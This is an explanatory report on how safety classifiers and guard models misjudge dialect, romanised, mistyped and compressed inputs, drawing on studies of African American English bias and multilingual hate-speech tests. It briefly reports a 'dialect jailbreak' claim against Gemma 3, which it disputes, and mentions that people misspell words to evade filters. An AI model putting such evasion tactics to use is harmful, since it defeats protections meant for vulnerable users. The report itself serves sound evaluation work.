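# When safety classifiers fail on degraded inputs, and who bears the errors

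## How a safety classifier turns a score into a decision

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores an input for harm, misuse or AI authorship and triggers an action when the score is high enough. Social media companies run them on posts, videos and comments. AI companies run misuse classifiers on chatbot requests to block or reroute those that seek help with dangerous work such as building weapons. Universities use AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote an essay, and fact-checkers use detectors for faked pictures and recordings.

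Developers build and test most of these systems on clean files and on standard text in languages with plenty of digital material, especially English. But people often write in dialect, mix two languages in a sentence, mistype on a phone, or share videos that have lost quality through repeated forwarding. An input is degraded if its form differs from that of the data developers used to build the classifier. Dialect can therefore count as degraded input because the training data contain too little of it, even though it is not defective language.

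### One post, from upload to action

If a woman in Chennai films an argument in the street, comments on it aloud in Tamil, types a caption in Tamil with Latin letters and uploads the video to TikTok, automated systems review it before anyone can watch it. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with California's attorney general, lists keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio among the signals these systems use. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) observe in *Think Outside the Data* that technology companies rely heavily on captions, transcripts and subtitles whatever the medium.

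A post like this one may therefore go through several conversions, called preprocessing, before a classifier scores it. Speech-recognition software transcribes the spoken comments. Other software cuts the video into frames and shrinks them to the image model's input size. A language-identification tool predicts the language of the caption, and the prediction determines which classifier handles the text, or whether a translation program turns it into English first. Some systems also reduce words to their stems, so that "threatened" and "threatening" count as one word.

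Errors can enter at each of these steps. The language of the caption is hard to identify because it is written in Latin letters. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) reports that a tool can outperform others on native-script text but fall far behind them on romanised text. Experts whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed had seen open-source collection tools mistake romanised and mixed-language posts for English because of the alphabet. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate-speech datasets for African languages, attributes the low accuracy of language-identification tools on African social media posts to people mixing languages and writing one language in more than one script. Stemming can also go wrong in Tamil, which builds thousands of words from a single root. Shahid and colleagues give the example of a Tamil word for nipples, often used in sexual harassment,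 which the software wrongly reduces to a stem meaning "sprout", so the harassment goes undetected.

A safety classifier outputs a number, often between 0 and 1. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses a spam filter to explain how that number becomes a decision. A score of 0.75 should mean a 75% chance that the email is spam, but the filter can only move the email or leave it, so somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which the system acts. With a threshold of 0.5, emails that score 0.51 and 0.99 both go to the spam folder. With a threshold of 0.95, only the second one does. Google advises against a threshold of 0.5 where harmful items are rare or where one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

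Platforms usually use one system to predict whether a post breaks the rules and another to act on that prediction. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer. TikTok removes a post automatically when confidence is high, mainly for clear-cut violations such as nudity, and passes less certain cases to moderators. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes much the same division. Such a system has in effect two thresholds, a high one for removal and a lower one for review. Meta also orders posts for review by how likely they are to break the rules, how severe the harm could be and how quickly people are sharing them.

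Removal is only one possible outcome for the woman in Chennai. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets the format of platforms' transparency reports in the EU, has separate columns for demotion, age restriction, labels, limits on interaction, loss of payments, and suspension or closure of an account. An AI-text detector may take no action itself and only give a teacher a percentage. The teacher then sets the threshold for acting on it, perhaps without consciously choosing one.

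Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to more advanced AI systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online. The company previously covered around 80 languages. People still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Wider coverage is welcome, but a system can cover a language and still make more errors in it than in others, which only error rates for each language can show.

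### Measuring the errors

A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes. The system flags a harmful input (a true positive, TP) or misses it (a false negative, FN). It flags a harmless input (a false positive, FP) or leaves it alone (a true negative, TN). For an AI-text detector, a false positive is human writing that it labels as AI. The usual performance measures are fractions calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

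| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless inputs that the system flags | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Miss rate, or false-negative rate | Share of harmful inputs that the system does not flag | FN / (FN + TP) |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Base rate | Share of all inputs that really are harmful | (TP + FN) / all inputs |

Many publications give recall, the share of harmful inputs that the system catches, which is 1 minus the miss rate. Google notes in its course material that raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives and increase misses, and lowering it does the opposite. Readers can therefore learn little about a classifier from one error rate alone, because a classifier that flags nothing has a false-positive rate of zero.

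Discrimination is how well a classifier ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones, before anyone chooses a threshold. The standard measure is AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful inputs caught against the false-positive rate at every threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines AUC more intuitively, as the probability that a randomly chosen harmless input scores lower than a randomly chosen harmful one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

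A classifier is well calibrated across languages if a score of 0.75 corresponds to the same probability of harm in Tamil as in English. Discrimination can be excellent even when calibration is poor. For example, halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but an input that scored 0.75 now scores 0.375 even though its probability of harm is the same.

All of these measures except a count of flags require knowing which inputs are harmful. Borkan and colleagues state this assumption and add that it does not hold in every use. This is a particular concern for dialect. If the people who label a test set misread friendly slang as abuse, and the classifier flags the same slang, the test will count those false positives as correct flags.

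### When harm is rare

A false-positive rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of flags are wrong. How many are wrong depends on the base rate.

Suppose a classifier screens one million messages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful messages and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It therefore correctly flags 900 harmful messages and misses 100, and it wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct.

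If the same classifier screens a million messages, of which 10% are harmful, it makes 90,000 correct flags and 9,000 wrong ones, so its precision is 91%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, its precision would be 99%. A classifier can therefore have high precision on a balanced test set even if most of its flags are wrong in live use. Precision can also differ between two languages with different base rates of harmful messages, even when the classifier's error rates are the same in both.

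Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse guide. It is 99.0% in the first example, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%. This is why Google warns against using accuracy for imbalanced data.

On its official reporting form, the European Commission asks companies for the accuracy, precision and recall of each classifier that removes content automatically. The largest platforms must also break down their accuracy indicators by the official languages of the member states. This is more than most companies used to publish, but the Commission does not ask for the false-positive rate, which readers cannot calculate from precision and recall without the base rate. The form also has no row for Tamil or Arabic, which are not official languages of any member state, or for dialects of the languages it lists.

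### When the scores shift

Base rates can make most flags wrong for everyone, but a different mechanism can make flags wrong more often for some people than for others, even when the same threshold applies to all.

Many classifiers compute a raw score on an open-ended scale before converting it into a probability. Suppose the raw scores of harmless messages follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If a dialect or typing noise raises these scores by 1, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and the system flags 9.2%. The shift is less than half the original distance from the mean to the threshold, but it multiplies the false-positive rate by about nine because the threshold is far out in the tail of the curve, where a small shift puts many more messages above it.

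Harmful messages shift too. Give them a curve of the same width centred on 3.61, so that 90% lie above the threshold, and the possibilities look like this:

| Change in scores for the group | False-positive rate | Miss rate | AUC within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 0.995 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 1.1% | 0.995 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 39% | 0.995 |
| Harmless scores rise by 1, harmful scores fall by 1 | 9.2% | 39% | 0.87 |

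When all of a group's scores rise or fall together, their ranking stays the same, and so does the group's AUC. An evaluator who computed AUC separately for each dialect would conclude that nothing was wrong. Borkan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing harmless inputs from one group with harmful inputs from everyone else. In the example with rising scores, AUC computed this way drops from 0.995 to 0.97. That drop is small given that false positives increase ninefold, which is a good reason to check error rates at the actual threshold as well.

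If all of a group's scores rise by 1, a threshold of 3.33 for that group restores the original error rates, provided that the operator can tell which messages belong to the group. If the ranking has blurred, no threshold can restore both error rates, and only a better classifier or better input would help. In the last row of the table, returning to a 1% false-positive rate would mean catching only 24% of harmful messages, and returning to a 90% catch rate would mean flagging 37% of harmless ones.

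Averages can hide this. Suppose that 5% of the million messages come from speakers of a dialect whose scores rise by 1, and that harm is equally rare in both groups. The overall false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.4%, which an operator might mistake for normal weekly variation. But the dialect speakers, who send only 5% of the messages, receive about a third of the wrong flags.

### Where degraded inputs come from

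Some inputs differ from the classifier's training data because of the writer's dialect. A word that appears in the training data mostly as an insult may be a greeting between friends in the dialect, so harmless posts score too high. An insult that exists only in the dialect may be absent from the training data, so abuse scores too low. If both happen in the same dialect, the scores separate abusive posts from harmless ones less reliably. Usage also changes over time. A Swahili specialist told Shahid and colleagues that people spread hatred around Kenya's 2007–08 election with the word *madoadoa* ("spots"), and around the 2022 election with a phrase from a popular song. A keyword list from the first election would have missed that phrase.

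Devices and keyboards also affect the text a classifier receives. People romanise a language because the Latin keyboard is at hand, leave out accents, hit the wrong key and let autocorrect replace a name. Language models split text into short pieces, and a misspelling can break a familiar word into pieces that rarely occurred together in training. An abusive message will most likely get a lower score, because the word that signalled abuse is no longer recognisable. But since people misspell on purpose to get round filters, a classifier may have learned to associate odd spelling with abuse and give a harmless message with typos a higher score.

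Pictures, sound and video can lose quality as people share them. Platforms compress files on upload, messaging apps may compress them again, and users take screenshots of screenshots. Compression can lower a fake video's score on a detector by erasing fine traces of manipulation, or raise a genuine video's score by leaving blocky patterns that resemble manipulation. Meta illustrates a related difficulty with a misleading image about public health. One copy is a screenshot that includes a computer's menu bar and should count as the same image. Another looks almost identical, but two changed words have made its headline true. Strict matching misses the screenshot, but loose matching removes the accurate version and millions of similar harmless posts across the platform.

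The system can also degrade a clear input itself, mainly through machine translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from researchers at Meta and two universities, points out that slurs and taboos often have no direct equivalent in another language. A slur translated as a neutral English noun gets a lower score, while a harmless idiom about killing or dying may get a higher one if it is translated word for word. Language models that have had safety training sometimes refuse to translate abuse, which leaves the classifier with no translation to score. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) therefore treats translation as a design choice with its own consequences. Translation can still be the right choice because English classifiers are relatively mature. *Translate, then Detect* finds that a good English translation often lets a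 classifier separate toxic from non-toxic text better than an off-the-shelf classifier does on the original.

### Who bears an error

A false positive first harms the person the system flags. Depending on the system, that person loses a post, an account, an audience or an income, is refused an answer to a legitimate question, or has to explain to a university that she wrote her own essay. She may be able to appeal, but an appeal takes time even when it succeeds.

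A miss harms the person the system was supposed to protect, such as the target of harassment or the buyer a swindler deceives. That person usually isn't told that a classifier scored the message and let it pass. With dialects and smaller languages, the people harmed by misses and by false positives often belong to the same community. Abuse in Tamil mostly reaches people who read Tamil, so a classifier that is poor at separating abusive Tamil messages from harmless ones can silence harmless speakers and also expose their community to abuse. Lowering a group's false-positive rate doesn't help the group if its miss rate rises in exchange.

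A classifier's errors create work for human reviewers. In the base-rate example, a team that checked every flag would read 10,890 messages to find 900 harmful ones, and the time spent on wrong flags would delay review of the harmful messages. Automation can also reduce reviewers' work. TikTok reports that the number of videos its moderators removed for shocking and graphic content fell by 60% over 2024 as automated systems took on more of them. Reviewers may repeat a classifier's errors on degraded inputs if they do not read the language or dialect in question, or if they work from the same faulty translation.

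The deployer, the company or institution that runs the classifier, chooses the threshold. It also pays for reviewers and appeals, loses users it wrongly flags, and risks fines or public anger over what it misses. It learns of most false positives only when somebody complains and of most misses only when somebody reports them. If a group does neither, perhaps because the complaint form is in English, errors affecting that group have little consequence for the deployer.

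## Toxicity classifiers and African American English

African American English (AAE), which linguists also call African American Vernacular English, has its own vocabulary and grammar. Many Black Americans speak it, as do some people who aren't Black. Toxicity classifiers, which score text for rude, abusive or hateful language, produce extra false positives on some dialects, and AAE is the best-documented case.

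Two papers showed that toxicity classifiers are biased against African American English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) traced the bias to the people who label training data. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found it in classifiers built from five different datasets. Both teams trained small classifiers of a kind that language models have since surpassed, so their figures can't be taken as the error rates of current systems. Their explanation of how the errors arise is less dated, because developers still train classifiers on human labels.

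### From an annotator's reading to a score

Sap and colleagues tried two sentences on Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's parent company. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity. "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African American English understand as equally harmless, scored 95%.

A classifier can arrive at such a score in four steps. First, researchers collect posts, often by searching for listed words, because abuse is too rare in a random sample. One widely used dataset of about 25,000 tweets, published in 2017, began with 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. Some of those terms are everyday words in AAE, so the search brought in many AAE tweets.

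Crowd workers then read each tweet on its own, without knowing who wrote it or to whom. A worker who doesn't know the dialect may mistake emphasis for an insult. Prejudice can also affect the ratings. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2026 paper, summarises a later study by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

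Next, the researchers combine several workers' answers into one label, usually by majority vote. Voting corrects individual slips but reinforces a misreading that most workers share. If each of five workers independently has a 60% chance of misreading a tweet, the majority gets it wrong 68% of the time, compared with 32% if each has a 40% chance.

Finally, a developer trains a classifier to reproduce the labels. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a tweet to get the logarithm of the odds that the tweet is offensive. Words that occur mostly in tweets labelled offensive get large weights. A weight of 4 multiplies the odds by about 55, so a single word could raise a tweet's score from 5% to 74%. When Sap and colleagues fitted such a model to a 2018 dataset of about 100,000 tweets, the two words with the largest weights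 for "hateful" were forms of the n-word ending in "-a" and "-as", which Black speakers commonly use without hostility.

### What the two papers measured

Neither team could observe directly who spoke AAE, so both used a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in 2016 from tens of millions of tweets with location tags. The model links the words in tweets to the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods the tweets came from, and estimates how likely a new tweet is to be in AAE or in "white-aligned" English. Sap and colleagues assigned a tweet to a dialect if the estimated probability was above 80%.

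The probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the 2017 dataset and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the 2018 dataset. Correlations with the most serious labels were much weaker, at 0.14 for "hateful" in the 2018 dataset and slightly below zero for "hate speech" in the 2017 dataset. Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets.

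| Error on held-back tweets | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2018 dataset: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2017 dataset: hateful or offensive tweets called harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 2018 dataset: hateful, abusive or spam tweets called harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

This is roughly the pattern to expect when all of a group's toxicity scores rise together. The classifiers wrongly flagged more of the non-toxic tweets by AAE speakers and missed more of the toxic tweets in white-aligned English.

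The 46.3% false positive rate is less reliable than it looks. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) divided the same dataset in the same way and found that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE test tweets as toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones. The rate is also specific to one label, so a tweet counts as a false positive if annotators called it hate speech and the classifier called it only offensive. The 2018 dataset gives stronger evidence, and its ratio is even larger. However, Xia and colleagues point out that mislabelled test tweets could make the true rates higher than the measured ones.

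The paper's best-known claim, that AAE tweets are "up to two times" more likely to be labelled offensive, comes from a different test. Sap and colleagues ran their classifiers on 56 million tweets without toxicity labels. The average probability of "offensive" was 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. They also ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The averages for those tweets were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors, a ratio of 1.5.

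To compare five datasets, Davidson and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on each, using logistic regression on words and short phrases. They applied each classifier to 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used black-aligned language and 14.5 million by people who mostly used white-aligned language.

| Training dataset | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
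| 2016, labelled by its authors | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| 2016, labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 2017, labelled by crowd workers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| 2017, labelled by crowd workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| 2017, labelled by its authors | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| 2018, labelled by crowd workers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
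| 2018, labelled by crowd workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Only one label, "racism" in the earliest dataset, went significantly more often to white-aligned tweets, and the classifier hardly ever assigned it. The annotators' expertise did not obviously help, since the dataset that feminist and anti-racist activists labelled produced a ratio of two.

These flagging rates show bias only if the two groups' tweets are about equally abusive. Sap and colleagues explicitly assume this about their unlabelled tweets, while Davidson and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a real difference. Their method is also partly circular, because the dialect model identifies AAE by its words, so a tweet may count as AAE partly because it contains a word that the classifier flags.

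The survey data avoid that circularity because people stated their own race, and a gap between racial groups remained. It was smaller than the gap between dialects, as one would expect if the classifier reacts to features of AAE that many Black users don't use on Twitter. Dialect is therefore an imperfect proxy for race, and a ratio for one should not be used as an estimate of the other.

### How much of the gap is swearing?

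Davidson and colleagues tried to separate dialect from word choice by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. The n-word ending in "-a" appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets with that word, most of the gaps between the two groups narrowed, and some reversed. The classifier trained on the 2017 crowd-labelled dataset classified 57.8% of these black-aligned tweets as hate speech, against 64.5% of the white-aligned ones.

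That classifier labeled more than 99% of each group's tweets containing the word either "offensive" or "hate speech", but one group used the word fifteen times as often. Comparing only tweets that contain the same keyword removes the part of the gap caused by this difference in use, even though it is a large part of the harm.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested profanity more directly. They took about 6,000 AAE tweets with swear words and replaced each swear word with a milder one, such as "butt" for "ass". A classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labeled 96.2% of the originals offensive, compared with 64.1% of the reworded tweets. Grammar seemed to matter little. In a wider sample of 50,000 AAE tweets, the classifier labeled 28% offensive overall and about the same share of tweets with *finna* ("about to") or the habitual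 *be* of "he be working". The rewording was imperfect, though. In a check of 50 tweets, 78% had both lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. The study also had no comparison group in Standard English, so we can't determine from it how much of the gap between dialects comes from swearing.

Swearing justifies these flags if the classifier is meant to enforce a ban on profanity, as on a children's forum, but not if it is meant to enforce a ban on abuse, unless the swearing is abusive. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) examined comments that Perspective scored high and human raters scored low, and 82% of them were cases of profanity, such as "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff".

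### Priming annotators and retraining classifiers

If annotators mislabel tweets because they misread the dialect, telling them about the dialect should improve the labels. Sap and colleagues tested this on 1,351 tweets with three separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third also saw the author's likely race. Asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the group given the dialect and 30.1% for the group given the race. Workers who saw the author's likely race were also less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally, but dialect information had no significant effect on those answers.

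Besides supplying a missing fact, the instructions told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them. Some workers may have read the tweets with more understanding, while others may have given the answer the researchers seemed to want or tried to avoid looking prejudiced. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and the experiment had no panel of AAE speakers whose judgements could serve as a standard. Sap and colleagues also did not train a classifier on the new labels. The drop of roughly ten points is still encouraging, because a modest change in individual answers can change many majority votes.

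Better information won't settle every label. Davidson and colleagues ask what a moderator should do when a white user directs the n-word ending in "-a" at a Black user. A classifier given only the text cannot distinguish this from a friendly exchange that uses the same words. Members of a community can also disagree about reclaimed slurs, and automated moderation fails to capture this disagreement, according to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026).

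Xia and colleagues kept the existing labels but changed how the classifier was trained. They added a second network, called an adversary, to predict a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation of it. Training rewards the classifier for predicting toxicity and for keeping the adversary from predicting dialect better than chance. On the 2018 dataset, false positives for abusive language in AAE fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while accuracy dropped by about one point. On the 2017 dataset, they rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues attribute the rise to the tiny number of harmless AAE tweets in that test set. That is plausible, but it also means that the classifier had few examples of harmless AAE to learn from, because nearly all of the plentiful AAE in the data was labeled toxic.

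### Commercial services and current models

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited classifiers that companies can rent instead of building their own. They sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI between March and August 2024. They tested the services on four collections of hateful and harmless text, swapped the names of groups in otherwise identical neutral sentences, and estimated how much each word contributed to a score.

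The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They overflagged counter-speech (replies that challenge hatred) and reclaimed slurs, which Perspective had also handled poorly in the earlier HateCheck tests. On HateXplain, a collection of short posts, every service wrongly flagged at least 41% of the harmless ones. The services also missed hatred expressed without slurs or group names. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of such material, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful statements while wrongly flagging only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC there was 0.83, so its scores separated hateful from harmless statements far better than its decisions suggest, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful ones.

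OpenAI's and Amazon's services did somewhat better overall. Hartmann and colleagues sorted their results by the group a text was about, and a post about Black people may not be written in AAE. The audit therefore shows that commercial services' error rates vary with the group being discussed, but it doesn't measure the gap between dialects.

Dias Oliva and colleagues studied a similar problem on drag queens' Twitter accounts, where mock insults and reclaimed slurs can be friendly. Hartmann and colleagues summarise the work as showing that Perspective systematically overflagged LGBTQ communities and counter-speech. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites further research in which harm-detection systems performed worst on texts by the communities they were supposed to protect.

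*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a free and widely used classifier, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the AAE tweets and 0.148 for the others, which Ghimire reports as 1.8 times higher. This is a small, single-author test with the same weaknesses as earlier ones: the tweets differ in topic, and Ghimire assumed that all of them were harmless. The median AAE score was only about 0.05, so most AAE tweets would not be flagged at ordinary thresholds, and a minority with high scores raised the average.

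Matched texts control for topic. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 messages in both dialects with the same content and asked 19 language models, including GPT-5, whether each was toxic. Eighteen of the models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often. The gap averaged 9 percentage points, or about two of the 20 messages. With so few messages, the consistent direction is better evidence than the size of the gap. The gap was far larger, 77 points, when the models were asked whether a text sounded professional. If developers use such models instead of crowd workers to label training data, the bias can pass into the next classifier much as it did in 2019.

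There seems to be no published test of how current guard models, such as Llama Guard, handle AAE. A guard model is a separate model that screens requests to a chatbot and its replies. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* audited guard models and found that people would have kept 91.3% of the content the models flagged, but its results concern mentions of groups such as transgender people and Central Americans.

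A chatbot can also refuse a request itself. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) report that Google's Gemma 3 evaded 630 requests when the user wrote "I'm Black Male" in Standard English, 116 when the instruction was in AAE, and 95 when it was in Standard English with no stated identity. They describe the drop from 630 to 116 as a fall in refusals and call it a "dialect jailbreak". But leaving out the stated identity explains the drop, and AAE brought slightly more evasions than Standard English without it. Most of these evasions were replies such as a request for the full prompt, and very few were safety refusals.

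The closest substitute for a guard-model test comes from image generation. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful image requests in five dialects of English, then tested three text filters on them. NSFW-T, an open-source filter, flagged more requests of both kinds in AAE than in Standard American English. The rate rose from 15.6% to 32.4% for harmless requests and from 71.6% to 88.1% for harmful ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught slightly fewer harmful requests in AAE (26.9%) than in Standard American English (30.0%), and it also caught fewer in the Arabic and German dialects.

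To test whether the filters were only reacting to unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the Standard English requests until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos did not reproduce the effect of the dialects. The direction of that effect also varied by dialect: NSFW-T wrongly flagged 43.8% of harmless requests in Chicano English, but a smaller share in Jamaican English than in Standard English. The dialect versions were machine-written, with spellings such as "da" for "the" that real users may use less often, so the sizes of these gaps may differ for real users.

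Kim and colleagues then retrained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T on equal shares of Standard English and the five dialects, and the gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from training on dialect text more often, which a developer can do even with a small collection of it. Each rewritten request kept the label of its Standard English original, so no annotator had to judge whether the dialect sounded offensive.

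## Five moderation models tested in eleven languages

Dialects of English share most of their vocabulary with the text that developers train classifiers on, while other languages may share almost none. To compare a system's errors across languages, researchers need test material that is about equally clear in each one. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, published in October 2026, Gabriel Sabadin, Nicola Harding and Sarah Kingston ran five freely available systems, from a word list to recent guard models, on such material in eleven languages. The guard models wrongly flagged harmless statements about equally often in most languages, but the share of hate they missed varied far more. One guard model missed 9% of the hate in English and 77% in Hindi typed in Latin letters.

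Sabadin and colleagues argue that moderation systems judge a message by its words when they should judge it by what it does. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is a warning sign if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but not if an older sibling is planning a surprise present. They know of no public dataset with such pairs for grooming or scams in any language, so their experiment covers only hate speech.

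### Harmless look-alikes and implicit hate

The test material began in English with *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which contains short statements for 29 functional tests. Each test checks whether a classifier can handle one kind of statement, such as a threat or a slur. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) added ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Spanish. Native-speaking experts adapted the English statements instead of translating them literally, and three native speakers labelled each of the 36,582 resulting statements. The Arabic is Egyptian, and the Hindi is written in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online is.

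Sabadin and colleagues used two kinds of statement from these suites, harmless look-alikes and implicit hate. Harmless look-alikes share words with hate speech but aren't hateful. They include neutral mentions of a group, replies that quote hate in order to condemn it, denials of a hateful claim and friendly swearing. The English ones also include reclaimed slurs, as in "We fought hard for queer rights." Each language has 882 to 973 look-alikes. Implicit hate demeans a group without any slur, swear word or open insult, and each language has 138 to 145 such statements.

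The simplest of the five systems is HurtLex, a list of offensive words in more than fifty languages, largely translated from an Italian original. It flags any statement that contains a listed word. The next is an open toxicity classifier that flags any statement it scores at 0.5 or higher. Its training data cover fourteen languages, including eight of the eleven tested.

The other three are guard models. Two are versions of Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode, which counts "controversial" text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. Sabadin and colleagues used the loose mode. In strict mode, the small version would have flagged at least 78% of the look-alikes in ten of the languages. The third guard model is PolyGuard, which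 has 7 billion parameters. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (*PolyGuard*, 2025) trained it on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, including all eleven tested here. About three-quarters of those examples came from machine translation.

Each cell in the table shows the percentage of harmless look-alikes that the system flagged, followed by the percentage of implicit hate that it missed.

| System | English | German | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
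|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53 / 61 | 31 / 83 | 4 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52 / 42 | 52 / 40 | 44 / 52 | 58 / 19 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41 / 15 | 50 / 33 | 43 / 50 | 23 / 72 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26 / 9 | 31 / 16 | 29 / 63 | 20 / 77 |
| PolyGuard | 61 / 1 | 65 / 6 | 69 / 16 | 57 / 40 |

### Coupling

The word list's errors depend on how much of a language it covers. It has many English entries that occur in the test, so it catches some of the hate but also flags half the harmless statements, which means English speakers are often silenced. Few of its Arabic entries match anything, and its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, so they match nothing typed in Latin letters. Arabic and Hindi speakers therefore get no protection from implicit hate.

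Languages with higher false-positive rates tend to have lower miss rates because a single setting determines both, a pattern Sabadin and colleagues call coupling. They measure it with a rank correlation, which would be −1 if ranking the languages by false positives exactly reversed their ranking by misses. For the word list it was −0.91. A longer list would reduce misses but increase false positives. When they put back very common words that they had removed, the English miss rate fell from 61% to 46%, but the false-positive rate rose from 53% to 70%.

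The toxicity classifier's false alarms and misses were also correlated (−0.73), but because its calibration differed between languages. Its typical score for a harmless look-alike was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42% of harmless statements and missed 54% of implicit hate in French, compared with 58% and 25% in Portuguese. Setting a separate threshold for each language could even out these errors but not remove many of them, because the classifier was little better than chance at ranking hateful statements above harmless ones in either language.

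The small Qwen3Guard showed no clear coupling. It flagged between 40% and 50% of the look-alikes in every language except Hindi, but its rate of missed implicit hate varied much more. It missed 15% in English, between 19% and 50% in the nine other languages, and 72% in Hindi. Counting only wrongly flagged posts would make the guard appear to treat speakers of the ten languages other than Hindi much alike.

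### Why few false positives can be a bad sign

The 8B guard had its lowest false-positive rate, 20%, in romanised Hindi. But it flagged only 23% of the implicit hate there, so it treated hateful and harmless statements almost alike. In English, it flagged 26% of harmless statements and 91% of implicit hate. If Alibaba published only false-positive rates, people writing in romanised Hindi would wrongly appear to be the best-treated group.

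Classifiers can detect implicit hate in romanised Hindi. The toxicity classifier missed only 19% of it, although it also flagged 58% of the harmless statements. In 2022, Röttger and colleagues had an even more one-sided result with a model they trained on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. It caught 85% of the implicit hate in Hindi, more than in any of the other nine languages, but wrongly flagged 90% of the statements that denied a hateful claim. Whether the same Hindi text produces mostly misses or mostly false positives therefore depends on the system.

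AUC, which measures how well a model ranks statements before anyone sets a threshold, reveals both problems. Sabadin and colleagues compared it with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful statements a speaker labelled hateful and the share of harmless ones they labelled harmless. For yes-or-no judgements, it equals AUC if a tie between a hateful and a harmless statement counts as half a correct ranking.

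| | English | German | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list (balanced accuracy) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
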